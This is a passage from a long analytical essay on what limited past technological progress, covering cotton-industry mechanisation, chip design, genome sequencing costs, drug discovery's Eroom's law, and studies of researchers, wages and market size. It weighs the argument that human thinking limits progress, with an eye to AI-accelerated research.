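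The limit also moved within the spinning process, from the final spinning to preparing the cotton. In Lancashire in 1755, one worker prepared cotton for every three who did the final spinning. In 1786, a Barcelona workshop that used 36-spindle jennies but still prepared cotton by hand had five preparers for every four spinners. According to World History Encyclopedia, the carding machine, which mechanised part of the preparation, cut labour costs far more than the water frame, which mechanised spinning.

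More cloth also meant more work for bleachers, who traditionally left cloth in open fields for weeks or months. Chemists shortened the process with chlorine in the 1780s and bleaching powder in 1799. Mills needed more raw cotton too. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 separated the fibre from the seeds much faster than people could by hand, which left picking as a slow step. Enslaved workers did most of the picking on American plantations. The average amount each picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862, largely because planters adopted better varieties of cotton.

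### Problems with the tidy version

O'Brien (2019), in *The Precocious Mechanization of a Global Industry*, rejects the account in which each machine created a shortage that the next one solved. He argues that Kay's shuttle spread too slowly and raised demand for yarn too little to explain the spinning machines. Most Lancashire cottons were also narrow, so their weavers gained less from the shuttle. Inventors had patented ways to spin more than one thread at a time as early as 1678, 55 years before Kay's patent.

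A shortage of yarn around Blackburn, where Hargreaves lived, probably encouraged him to invent the jenny, but the shuttle was not the main cause of that shortage. Demand for cotton cloth was growing, and wool manufacturers were competing for the same spinners. From about 1750, some cotton manufacturers also made weavers responsible for getting their yarn spun. A small jenny that a weaver's children could use at home suited these weavers very well.

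O'Brien also finds that textile patents clustered around improvements to machines that already worked as prototypes, rather than around shortages. This suggests that inventors were responding to technical opportunities as much as to need. But patents are an imperfect guide to when people began working on a problem. Hargreaves didn't patent the jenny until 1770, several years after he invented it.

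His most damaging criticism is that the model fits almost any history and doesn't explain why some delays are longer than others. If a response after six years and one after 31 both count as confirmation, the model can't predict how long the next shortage will last. *The curious history and imminent demise of the challenge and response model* (O'Brien, Griffiths and Hunt, 1998) predicted that the model would soon be abandoned, but it has survived.

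Arkwright's water frame relieved a shortage of yarn and also gave weavers a new product to make. Simplified accounts miss this because they treat each machine as a way to make more of the same thing. Before Arkwright, Lancashire weavers generally used linen for the lengthwise threads of their "cotton" cloth. His machines spun cotton strong enough to replace it, and the historian John Styles dates the first all-cotton British calico made with this yarn to about 1773.

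### When total progress accelerates

Moving the limit raises output, but whether growth accelerates depends on how far away the next limit is and how long people take to remove it. Suppose the laboratory spends ten years raising its output from 10 to 15, an average growth rate of 4.1 percent a year. If the next, much bigger improvement, from 15 to 40, also takes ten years, growth rises to 10.3 percent a year. If it takes 24 years, growth stays about the same, and if it takes 40 years, growth falls to 2.5 percent. Ever larger breakthroughs can therefore produce slower growth if the waits between them lengthen even more.

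The waits are shorter if people start working on a limit before they reach it. For example, the laboratory could look for faster ways to make materials while it was still short of designs. Something like this happened in electric power, where many inventors worked independently on generators, transformers, lamps and motors. They often solved the same problem at about the same time, according to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020).

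It also matters whether the people who notice a problem can fix it. Rosenberg suggests that manufacturing had an advantage over farming because factories employed mechanics who could often correct an imbalance themselves, while many of farmers' problems had to wait for specialists in subjects such as genetics and soil chemistry. Even good engineers sometimes needed outside help. James Watt could not get an accurate cylinder for his steam engine and tried to seal the gaps in an early one with felt, paper and oiled rags. The engine became commercially practical only when he could use John Wilkinson's boring mill.

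The boring mill helped Watt make a better steam engine, and by the 1790s steam engines were driving spinning mules. This is closer to a feedback loop than the sequence from shuttle to jenny to power loom. Cheaper yarn gave other people a reason to want a power loom, but it did almost nothing to help Cartwright design one. If people have to find each improvement without much help from the last one, there is no particular reason for the waits between improvements to get shorter. The history of cotton is therefore good evidence that limits move, but weak evidence about what happens when a technology speeds up its own development.

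### Did inventors supply every fix?

Human inventors supplied the fixes in the cotton sequence, in the sense that they designed all the machines. O'Brien considers them indispensable and scorns the idea that someone else would eventually have built the same machines. The simultaneous inventions in electric power suggest that individual inventors were replaceable, but they don't show that the industry could have managed without inventors altogether.

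The argument that human thinking is the limit depends on whether a lack of ideas was holding up progress, and sometimes it wasn't. Lewis Paul patented a roller-spinning machine in 1738, and Arkwright drew on its design for the water frame 31 years later. Inventors also needed skilled craftsmen and money. Cartwright hired a smith and a carpenter to build his loom and relied on his family's fortune, while Crompton's mother seems to have supported him during the six years he spent on the mule. Faster thinking would have shortened some of this work, but the inventors would still have needed money.

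Opposition also caused delays. *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history, reports that Kay had to leave Colchester in 1738 because of his shuttle, Leeds in 1745 because of a power loom, and later Bury. In other cases, conflict with workers encouraged invention. After skilled mule-spinners went on strike, Manchester manufacturers appealed to the engineer Richard Roberts, who responded in 1825 with a mule that needed far less skill to operate. Rosenberg regards the fear of strikes as a reason for invention, separate from the level of wages.

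Raw cotton is the clearest exception. Much of the extra supply came from more land and more enslaved labour. Fibre length also mattered, because early spinning machines worked poorly with the short cotton that much of Europe imported from the eastern Mediterranean. Lancashire mostly used longer-fibred American varieties. The University of Kansas' *Book details how Native American cotton selection led to the Industrial Revolution* (2015) describes the historian Edmund Russell's argument that Native American growers made mechanisation possible by selecting such plants. This selection took place long before Lancashire's yarn shortage.

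In *More/Better Machines*, Bessen calculates that an American weaver in 1902 made over 25 times as much cloth per hour as one in 1802. The later weaver ran seven or eight power looms instead of one hand loom, so output per loom rose only three- or fourfold. Bessen attributes almost all of the growth to technical change, but he finds that much of the labour saving came from what weavers learned rather than from inventions.

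Their attention then became the limit. In 1880 an American weaver typically looked after six looms, and each loom needed a fresh supply of yarn at least once every eight minutes, so the weaver was interrupted every 80 seconds or less. Looms running twice as fast would have needed yarn twice as often, so a weaver who was already fully occupied could have looked after only half as many looms and produced no more cloth.

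## Three fields whose tools outran their results

In chip design, genome sequencing and drug discovery, the tools improved much faster than the results people wanted from them. The limit may have been human thinking. If so, human thinking should account for most of the time and money these fields still needed after the tools had improved.

### Chip design and the productivity gap

In 1997 SEMATECH, a consortium of chip makers, warned that engineers were falling behind the factories. They were falling behind even though they had automated design tools, which turn an engineer's written description of a circuit into a detailed layout. Manufacturing capability was growing by about 40 percent a year and design capability by about 20 percent, according to *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (Foster, 2013). Over ten years, those rates would multiply the factories' capacity by 29 and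 each engineer's output by only 6. To use all the new transistors, a company would need nearly five times as many engineers.

The warning also appeared in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the chip industry's joint forecast. ITRS's *Design* (2001) reports that manufacturing took weeks, with little uncertainty, while designing a chip and verifying it (checking that the design works as intended) took months or years. The one-off cost of preparing to manufacture a chip was just reaching $1 million, while that of designing it was often tens of millions. These figures exclude the cost of the factory, which is spread over many designs, but they are otherwise what one would expect if engineers were the limit.

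Another chapter of the 2001 roadmap describes a scenario in which designers become only 42 percent more productive with each generation of manufacturing technology. Each generation roughly doubles the number of transistors that fit in a given area. The table applies those two rates to a team that can design a whole chip from scratch at the start and never gets more people or time.

| Generation | Transistors that fit on the chip | Transistors the team can design | Share of the chip |
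|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1st | 2 | 1.4 | 71% |
| 2nd | 4 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 3rd | 8 | 2.9 | 36% |
| 4th | 16 | 4.1 | 25% |
| 5th | 32 | 5.8 | 18% |

The team has to fill the rest of the chip with memory, which repeats one small circuit many times, or with blocks from earlier designs. ITRS calculated that designers' productivity would have to double with each generation for them to stay free to choose what went on the chip.

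A company can save a lot of design work by putting eight copies of one processor core on a chip instead of designing eight different cores. But its engineers then have to verify that the cores share data correctly, which isn't necessary with a single core. Reuse therefore moves some of the work from design to verification, and a design fault missed there can force the company to pay for manufacturing preparations again.

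Foster concluded that the industry never felt the effects of the gap, and looked for the reasons in a 2012 survey of how companies verify their chips. The original warning may also have been partly a call to action. In a presentation on the roadmap, Kahng (2002) listed "requirement" versus "prediction" as one of the roadmap's tensions. If companies improved their tools and reused more blocks because they read the forecast, it wasn't necessarily mistaken just because it didn't come true.

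In the same year as Foster's talk, ITRS described a different gap, which it called a "design capability gap". Its *System Drivers Summary* (2013) reports that manufacturing methods were still delivering the density that Moore's law called for, but that the density of actual products had grown only 1.6-fold per generation since 2007. At that rate, products would have about 4 times as many transistors per unit of area after three generations, when 8 times was possible. Slow design work may be one cause, but limits on power could also contribute. The 2001 roadmap had already examined how power limits would change the mix of circuits on a chip, and more engineers can't remove those limits just by designing faster.

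Chip design supports the human-limit claim fairly well. Engineers did the slow, expensive part of the work, and companies coped by giving them less to design from scratch. It is harder to say how much of that time the engineers spent thinking. The former Intel engineer who answered Yudkowsky expected much faster computers to speed up design cycles enormously, which suggests that engineers spent a lot of time waiting for simulations or working around the limits of those simulations. AI that designed and verified new circuits would take on the slow work directly, but it would still need the simulations.

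### Cheap genomes and expensive answers

Reading a human genome, the full sequence of a person's DNA, once took a huge amount of labour. At workshops in 1985 and 1986, estimates of the work needed for the first one reached tens of thousands of person-years, according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost of sequencing at the centres it funds since 2001. The table divides these cost figures into three periods.

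| Period | Cost per genome at the start | Cost at the end | Average time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to January 2012 | $7.1 million | $7,666 | 5 months |
| January 2012 to May 2022 | $7,666 | $562 | 33 months |

The cost fell about 170,000-fold in total. Had it halved every two years, the usual comparison with Moore's law, it would have fallen about 1,300-fold. The steepest part of the fall began when the centres switched to a new kind of sequencing machine that reads many DNA fragments at once. Progress was much slower after 2012, so the pattern was a large jump from a new technology, not a feedback loop whose doubling times kept shrinking.

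NHGRI leaves several costs out of this series, including identifying variants (the places where a person's DNA differs from a reference genome) and interpreting them. Doctors order a genome to find out which variant, if any, explains a patient's illness. By 2010, geneticists were worried that finding this out would stay expensive. At a meeting that year, researchers described diagnoses that had required teams of biologists, geneticists, pathologists, physicians, counsellors and computer specialists. A slogan for the worry was "the $1000 genome and the $100,000 analysis", though in January 2010 sequencing alone still cost about $47,000.

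In routine medicine, the analysis was much cheaper than that. *The complete costs of genome sequencing* (Schwarze, Buchanan and colleagues, 2019) added up the cost of every step at a laboratory in Oxford, mostly with data from 2016. For a rare disease, the laboratory usually sequenced the patient and both parents, because the parents' DNA helps rule out harmless variants. The whole test cost £7,050, or £2,350 per genome. The cost per genome was more than twice NHGRI's figure for November 2016, but interpretation explains little of the difference.

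| Part of the test for a rare disease | Share of cost before overheads |
|---|---|
| Running the sequencing machines | 79% |
| Data analysis and interpretation | 7% |
| Preparing the DNA for sequencing | 7% |
| Writing the report | 4% |
| Everything else | 3% |

Most of the sequencing cost was for chemicals and other consumables. Interpretation took a clinical scientist about 12 hours, which cost £313. The laboratory kept the work manageable by using software to search for variants in genes already known to cause the patient's kind of illness.

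This estimate leaves out the hardest cases. When no known gene explained the illness, researchers looked at many more variants and sometimes had to test in the laboratory whether one was harmful. Schwarze and colleagues excluded this research from their main figures because it varied so much from patient to patient. Some of these cases might well have needed the kind of team that people worried about in 2010, but they also needed experiments, so even here expert thinking was only part of the remaining work.

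More recent figures are similar. In *Implementing whole genome and transcriptome sequencing for cancer patients in routine healthcare*, Altbürger, Menzel and colleagues (2026) calculated what it costs a hospital in Heidelberg to read both a tumour's DNA and its RNA, which indicates which genes are active. Each case cost between €3,455 and €7,611, depending mainly on how many cases the hospital handled and how much spare staff and equipment it kept. The largest item, at €2,060, was the flow cell, a disposable part in which the sequencing takes place. Altbürger and colleagues think new technology or more competition between suppliers could reduce this cost. If competition would help, part of the remaining expense comes from what suppliers can charge and has little to do with how hard the science is.

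The same pattern appears in genome sequencing. In *The cost and cost-effectiveness of whole-exome and whole-genome sequencing*, McElwee, Sansom and colleagues (2026) reviewed 130 studies published up to 2024. In the studies that costed each step in detail, a single genome, including interpretation, cost about £2,100 to £4,400 in 2024 prices. Cheaper sequencing has still been useful. All six studies that weighed the cost of diagnostic sequencing against patients' length and quality of life found at least one way of using it that was good value for some group of patients.

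AI can already reduce the amount of material that experts have to review. *Balancing automation and expertise* (2026) describes a British study of patients tested for genes that cause lupus, an immune disease. The ordinary method left experts with 8,391 variants to review by hand, compared with 2,906 when they used AI. At an assumed five minutes per variant, AI would have saved 457 hours, but nobody timed the actual work.

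Even a much bigger improvement would reduce the cost only slightly. In Heidelberg, the time biologists spend interpreting variants and drafting reports accounts for 1 to 4 percent of the cost of each case. The hospital's figures exclude the meetings where specialists decide on treatment, so the full share for human work is larger by an unknown amount.

Interpretation could become a more serious limit if far more people had their genomes sequenced. A scientist who spent 12 hours on each rare-disease case could finish about 140 a year, given the working hours that Schwarze and colleagues assumed. Interpreting a million cases in a year would take more than 7,000 scientists, however cheap sequencing became. Even when human work is a small part of the cost of each test, the need to find and train people can prevent a health service from expanding testing quickly.

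Sequencing is a mixed case. Machines replaced most of the human labour needed to read a genome, and the largest remaining cost in routine testing was consumables, not expert thought. Expert thought matters more for patients whose illness nobody can yet explain.

### Drug discovery and Eroom's law

In drug discovery, results per dollar got worse even as the tools improved. The number of new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved roughly every nine years between 1950 and 2010, falling about a hundredfold in total. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend "Eroom's law", which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

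Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* lists tools that spread or became vastly cheaper over the same period, including DNA sequencing, computer-aided drug design and high-throughput screening, in which machines test large numbers of chemical compounds. The number of drugs approved each year held fairly steady at 20 to 30 until around 2010, so the decline came from companies spending far more on each drug. Approvals are a crude measure, because they give a drug that saves millions of people the same weight as one that barely improves on its rivals. But several financial measures of research productivity fell too.

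One of Scannell's explanations is that new drugs have to compete with old ones. When a patent expires, other companies can sell the drug as a cheap generic that works just as well. Over 90 percent of American prescriptions are now for generics, up from about a third in 1994. A slightly better antidepressant may be no harder to discover than before, but it has to compete with good, cheap alternatives, so companies move to diseases where research has had less success. Because the problem is demand, cleverer researchers might find the new antidepressant faster, but they couldn't make it much more profitable.

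His other main explanation is that researchers gave up productive methods. Doctors in the 1950s and 1960s tried experimental treatments on many patients in ways that would horrify people today. Researchers now rely more on substitutes for patients, such as mice, cells in a dish and computer models. A substitute has high "predictive validity" if it ranks potential drugs in the same order as tests on patients would.

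Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, argue that small changes in predictive validity can matter more than huge changes in the number of compounds tested. For example, suppose a laboratory tests compounds on mice and picks the one with the best score. If scores and true benefits to patients both follow normal distributions, the chosen compound's expected benefit is its expected score multiplied by the correlation between scores and benefits. The table gives that benefit in standard deviations above the average compound.

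| Compounds tested | Correlation of 0.3 | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.30 |
| 100,000 | 1.32 | 1.75 |

Testing 100 times as many compounds helps about as much as raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.4. If a laboratory screened 100 times as many compounds but moved to a disease where results in mice predicted results in people slightly less well, the two changes would roughly cancel out.

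Scannell thinks this happened to the drug industry. Animal tests were good at predicting which drugs would work against bacterial infections and high blood pressure, so researchers used them to find effective ones. Once those drugs became cheap generics, companies had little reason to keep using the tests. That left diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, for which the available tests are poor. By 2018, about 1,500 potential cancer drugs were in human trials, chosen with laboratory and animal tests that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

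A company that develops a better test can't keep most of the benefit. Once a trial confirms that a new way of attacking a disease works, competitors can copy the approach without paying for the test that led to it. A new compound is easier to protect with a patent, so companies may spend too much on compounds and too little on finding out which of them will work. In principle, governments or charities could pay for better tests, so this limit comes from incentives and money as well as biology.

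### Whether the decline ended

The decline in approvals per research dollar stopped around 2010, and Scannell describes the recovery since then as modest. The number of approvals roughly doubled, but each new drug could treat fewer patients on average. One reason is that companies worked more on rare diseases, including some with a simple genetic cause. Researchers can create fairly good tests for those diseases, so the recovery fits his explanation. It also means cheap sequencing eventually helped in the part of medicine where genes were a good guide to treatment.

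IQVIA, a research company, counted a healthy 79 new drugs launched worldwide in 2025. But development hasn't become faster. It took 9.7 years on average in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

Financial returns have also improved, but only because of new weight-loss and diabetes drugs, which have not made research more efficient in general. Deloitte's *Measuring the return from pharmaceutical innovation* (2026) gives a forecast return on research of 7.0 percent for 20 leading companies in 2025, up from 5.9 percent the year before. Without these drugs, the return fell from 3.8 to 2.9 percent.

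Much of the remaining cost comes from testing drugs on people. Development, the stage after discovery and animal testing, takes 50 to 58 percent of research spending at large companies, according to *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* (2024). If AI made all the earlier work free, a new drug would still cost at least half as much as it does now. Tying up money for many years accounts for a third to a half of the total cost, so long trials are expensive even when they require little work from researchers.

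Good judgement could still make a big difference. If the success rate of drugs in trials doubled, companies would need to find and test only half as many for each approval, which would cut the cost per approved drug by about half. They would save about as much if all the work before trials were free. Whether AI can achieve this depends on the data it can learn from. Scannell expects only modest help from AI in the near term because the data on poorly treated diseases are bad, and generating better data takes time and money. He made this forecast before the AI research systems of 2025 and 2026, but those systems also need good biological data.

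### AI tools and drug development in 2026

In 2026, *Nature* published papers on two systems that propose scientific hypotheses, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse. Robin identified a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman accepts that the systems do weeks or months of reading and analysis in hours, but argues that these tasks rarely hold up biomedical research. Growing cells, breeding mice and recruiting patients take much longer. In his example, reading and forming hypotheses take 5 percent of a project's time, so making them 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5 percent.

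The work on Robin illustrates his point. According to a commenter on Blekhman's essay, Robin proposed testing treatments on one type of cell, but the laboratory used another because it was available sooner.

The 5 percent figure is only an illustration. As in the dispute over *AI 2027*, better choices of what to test could make up for some slow steps. Blekhman's argument is therefore stronger against claims that AI speeds up each project than against claims that it helps researchers choose better projects.

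He also describes a start-up called Capable, which announced that it could go from an AI-designed drug to experimental results in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. To go so fast, the company built its own animal-testing facility, got its procedures approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman takes this as evidence that AI wasn't the source of the speed. It is also evidence that companies can shorten some physical steps in early experiments if they are willing to pay. Trials that have to follow patients for years will be much harder to shorten.

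Deloitte's *Weight loss drugs boom drives pharma R&D returns* reports that by 2026 AI had neither reduced research costs nor sped up development across the drug industry as a whole, and had probably raised the cost per drug. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports an early benefit for individual projects that use AI. Both findings can be true, since a minority of projects can do better without changing the industry's average. Companies may also have used AI on the projects most likely to succeed anyway.

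Drug discovery is therefore evidence for limits other than researchers' thinking, mainly clinical trials, disease models that represent patients poorly, and competition from old drugs. Although people are involved in all three, faster thinking by researchers would not make a patient's disease progress faster or an old drug more expensive.

These three fields are not a fair sample of technology in general, because they stand out for having tools that improved much more than their results. They are still useful for comparing which limits remained after the tools improved.

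| Field | How much the tools improved | What happened to the results | What took most of the remaining time or money | Bearing on the human-limit claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Manufacturing capability grew about 40% a year, and design capability about 20% | Chips kept improving, with more reused blocks, but density fell short of what factories allowed | Designing and verifying circuits | Supports it, though reuse eased the limit |
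| Genome sequencing | The cost per genome fell about 170,000-fold from 2001 to 2022 | Useful diagnoses, but a full clinical test still costs thousands of pounds | Consumables in routine cases, experts and experiments in unexplained ones | Mixed |
| Drug discovery | Sequencing and other tools became vastly cheaper | Approvals per research dollar fell about 100-fold from 1950 to 2010, then recovered modestly | Trials on patients, often of drugs that fail | Supports another limit |

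## Whether thinking, capital, materials or demand limited past progress

Different things slowed work on chips, genomes and drugs, so these fields can't show what limited progress in general. Economists and historians have argued about that for decades. Some think knowledge and inventive people were scarce, while others emphasise wages, energy, customers or the supply of undiscovered ideas.

### Knowledge and inventive people

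The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that people invented useful techniques throughout history, but usually without knowing why they worked, which made the techniques hard to improve. In eighteenth-century Europe, especially in Britain, scientists, craftsmen and manufacturers began to share what they knew through books, societies and letters. Mokyr thinks the growing understanding of why techniques worked kept invention going, whereas earlier bursts of invention had died out.

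Smallpox vaccination illustrates this well. Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that infection with cowpox protected people against smallpox, but he did not know why. More than 80 years passed before Louis Pasteur's laboratory produced the next vaccine, with the help of the theory that germs cause disease. Early cotton machines fit the argument less well, because James Hargreaves needed no new science to invent the spinning jenny. Mokyr also credits Britain's unusually skilled mechanics, and their skill accounts for some of these cases.

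In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a mathematical model in which the number of people limits progress. Everyone has the same small chance of having a useful idea, and everyone can use the ideas others have had, so a larger population improves technology faster. For most of history, better technology fed more people instead of making them richer, so the population's growth rate was proportional to its size. If 100 million people grow by 0.1 percent a year, a billion grow by 1 percent. The same equation describes Yudkowsky's engineers who run on their own chips, and its solution also reaches infinity at a finite date.

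Kremer found that world population roughly followed this pattern until the 1960s. He also compared regions that rising seas cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size. But four regions are a small sample, and the larger regions also had more kinds of crops and animals, which could explain their lead.

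If the model is right, one feedback loop sped up for thousands of years because it produced more people, who could have more ideas. It stopped accelerating when richer parents chose to have fewer children. This is some of the best historical support for the claim that human researchers limit progress, although people in the model also represent farmers, customers and everyone else.

### Wages, energy and machines

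Allen (2009), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, calculated that using a spinning jenny would have been profitable in Britain, where wages were exceptionally high compared with the price of machines, but not in France or India. Developing an invention also costs money, so he concluded that only the British had a good reason to develop the jenny, whatever the quality of other countries' institutions or culture.

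Suppose a machine costs $100, needs $10 of upkeep a year, lasts ten years and saves 50 days of work a year. In a country where a day's work costs $1, the owner gains $40 a year and recovers the price in two and a half years. In a country where it costs 30 cents, the owner gains $5 a year and recovers only half the price over the machine's life. An inventor in the second country could be just as clever and still have no reason to build the machine.

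The result for France depends on working hours. Allen's calculation in effect assumes that spinners would have worked less as they became more productive. Without that assumption, the jenny would have been profitable in France too. In the example, an owner in the low-wage country who ran the machine three times as long, and could sell the extra yarn, would gain $35 a year and recover the price in under three years. French manufacturers were very slow to adopt the jenny, so if it would have been profitable, something else must have held them back.

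High wages also make labour expensive only if workers don't produce correspondingly more. Mokyr and other critics of Allen think well-fed, skilled British workers did produce more.

Energy was also remarkably cheap in Britain. Allen, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, notes that the steam engine and the coke blast furnace, like the spinning machines, used more coal and capital relative to labour. Modern evidence also suggests that energy prices influence invention. Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation*, cite a study of air conditioners sold by Sears. Between 1960 and 1980 the air conditioners became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. In the 1980s, after energy prices had risen, their efficiency improved a lot while their prices hardly fell. Engineers made progress in both periods, so the study is better evidence that energy prices affect the direction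 of invention than that they set its overall pace.

### Customers

The economist Jacob Schmookler thought people invented mainly for profit, so they invented more for larger markets. He titled one chapter of *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) "The amount of invention is governed by the extent of the market." He found that patents and sales tended to rise together across industries and argued that sales were mostly the cause.

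In 1979, David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg published a well-known critique of this kind of research, objecting that many studies confused demand with need. People with malaria, for example, badly need better drugs but can't pay much for them. Almost any successful invention meets some need, so finding one afterwards is little evidence that demand led to the invention. Invention can also cause sales to grow, by making a product cheaper or better.

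The critique weakens the claim that demand alone governs invention, but demand may still matter a lot. People wanted cures for infections long before anyone could make them, and companies have neglected some cures they probably could make.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Progress may depend on how many good ideas remain, whoever is looking for them. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) divided the growth rate of various technologies by the number of researchers working on them. Doubling computer chip density came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density kept growing by about 35 percent a year, so growth per researcher fell by about 7 percent a year. Crop yields grew at a steady 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, while research to improve them rose 6- to 24-fold, depending on the crop.

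This count of "researchers" is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. Buying a microscope therefore raises the count, so the figures can't separate a shortage of people from a shortage of equipment.

The figures are also less discouraging when converted into returns to research. If chip research grew by 7 percent a year for a long time, cumulative effort grew at about the same rate. Density grew five times as fast, which implies returns of about 5. If engineers ran on the chips they designed, returns would only have to exceed 1 for progress to run away. So chip ideas could get much harder to find and still come fast enough to sustain a runaway, provided that nothing else ran short.

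Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object to comparing this year's growth with this year's number of researchers. Agricultural research can take decades to have its full effect, and some of it only replaces knowledge that has stopped being useful, for instance because pests have adapted. If a field has 1,000 useful ideas and 15 percent become obsolete each year, researchers need 150 new ones a year to keep the total at 1,000. In models of this kind, a constant amount of research eventually produces no growth, even if researchers remain as productive as before.

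Alston and Pardey calculate that American productivity growth per unit of research fell by a factor of 38 between 1935 and 2005, but they dispute that this shows researchers have become less productive.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) offers a different reply by counting ideas directly, using patents by US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research rose on average, and firms that patented more still grew faster, but the part of firms' growth that patents didn't explain declined. According to an essay on this work in the magazine Asterisk, patents per research dollar rose by about 50 percent from 1977, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. Firms also produced three times as many "breakthrough" patents per dollar, meaning patents whose wording differs from earlier ones but resembles later ones.

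Asterisk's explanation is that the most productive companies no longer gain customers from weaker ones. That could explain slow growth across the economy, but it doesn't explain the chip results, because Bloom and colleagues measured chip density rather than commercial success. Patents are also an awkward unit, because companies can patent smaller steps. The stock market value of the average patent has fallen, either because markets reward good inventions less or because the inventions are less useful.

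### Refugee chemists in the United States

In historical data, researchers, money and customers usually increase together, so it is hard to tell which one caused progress. Some economists have therefore looked for events that changed one of them for unrelated reasons.

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) identified 535 chemists at German and Austrian universities. The Nazis dismissed 93 of them, and 26 later worked in the United States.

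Moser and colleagues compared American patents from 1920 to 1970 in 60 technology classes where émigré German chemists held patents and 106 where only other German chemists did. After 1933, patenting by US inventors rose 31 percent more in the émigrés' classes.

The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, so Moser and colleagues used the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when none of them could have been planning an American career. This gave an increase of 71 percent. The larger figure suggests that émigrés tended to end up in less promising fields, which fits the history. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, rejected the eminent biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish. The estimate fell most when Moser and colleagues allowed each class to continue its own earlier trend, so its exact size is uncertain.

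The increase came from people who entered the émigrés' fields, not from existing inventors becoming more productive. Most of these entrants had never patented in any of the 166 classes before. So a few experts had a large effect by drawing in many others, although younger refugees whom the study didn't count probably contributed to the increase too. The entrants must also have found money, equipment and employers. This is strong evidence that knowledge was scarce in American chemistry and that other inputs could expand to make use of it.

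### Soviet mathematicians and a fixed number of posts

Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, studied an influx of researchers into a field that had little room for them. Soviet and American mathematicians had worked apart for decades and specialised in different subjects. Just before the Soviet Union collapsed, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper, but only 0.06 in statistics. About 1,050 then emigrated, 336 of them to the United States, and they were much more productive than the average American mathematician.

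Borjas and Doran used Americans' earlier careers to predict how many papers the Americans would publish in 1992–1999, then compared the predictions with the actual numbers.

| Group | Predicted papers a year | Actual papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Americans whose subjects overlapped most with Soviet work (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans whose subjects overlapped least (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 |
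| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 |

Papers by Soviet émigrés roughly made up for the ones that Americans no longer wrote, most likely because the number of university posts barely grew. Departments that trained PhDs had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990 and only 6,147 in 1994. Harvard's president and the chairman of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in, and all refused. Some Americans moved to lower-ranked universities or left research.

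Extra thinkers need salaries and time to work even in mathematics, where they might be expected to help more than in almost any other field because the work requires very little equipment. Journals also had limited space, so published papers are a poor measure of what mathematicians discovered. The statistician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years until a Soviet visitor gave him access to work that nobody he knew in America could have shown him.

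The evidence that total output didn't rise is also weaker over a longer period. For 1992–2008, Borjas and Doran estimate that mathematicians in America published 284 more papers a year than they would have without the influx, with a standard error of 166. The émigrés published about 433 a year. The estimate is too imprecise to show whether their papers displaced almost as many by other mathematicians or none at all.

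### Ageing customers and new drugs

Acemoglu and Linn tested the effect of demand using the ageing of the baby boomers, which changed the size of drug markets for reasons unrelated to science. People of different ages buy different drugs, so as this large generation grew older, the potential market shrank for drugs used by young people and grew for those used by middle-aged people. They held each age group's spending pattern fixed, so a successful new drug couldn't make its own market look larger.

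Across 33 categories of drugs between 1970 and 2000, a 1 percent increase in the potential market led to about 4 percent more new drugs, excluding generics. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the increase was 4 to 6 percent. Actual sales also rose by about 4 percent for each 1 percent increase in the potential market, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to actual sales.

Other estimates are lower. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, by Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues, found that a 1 percent larger market led to about 0.25 percent more new drugs. Demand may also affect the later stages of drug development more than the science behind them. *Market Size and Research*, by Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), found no sign that Medicare Part D, which extended prescription cover for older Americans, affected biomedical research in the following decade.

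Acemoglu and Linn compared categories of drugs. If companies moved a fixed number of researchers from contraceptives to heart drugs, the study would find a strong effect of demand even though the total amount of research hadn't changed. The study therefore shows that demand influences which drugs companies develop, but not how much it influences the amount of research they do overall.

### Several limits at once

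A study that changes one input measures one elasticity, and nothing prevents the elasticities of several inputs from all being positive. Suppose progress is proportional to

researchers^0.5 × equipment^0.3 × market size^0.2

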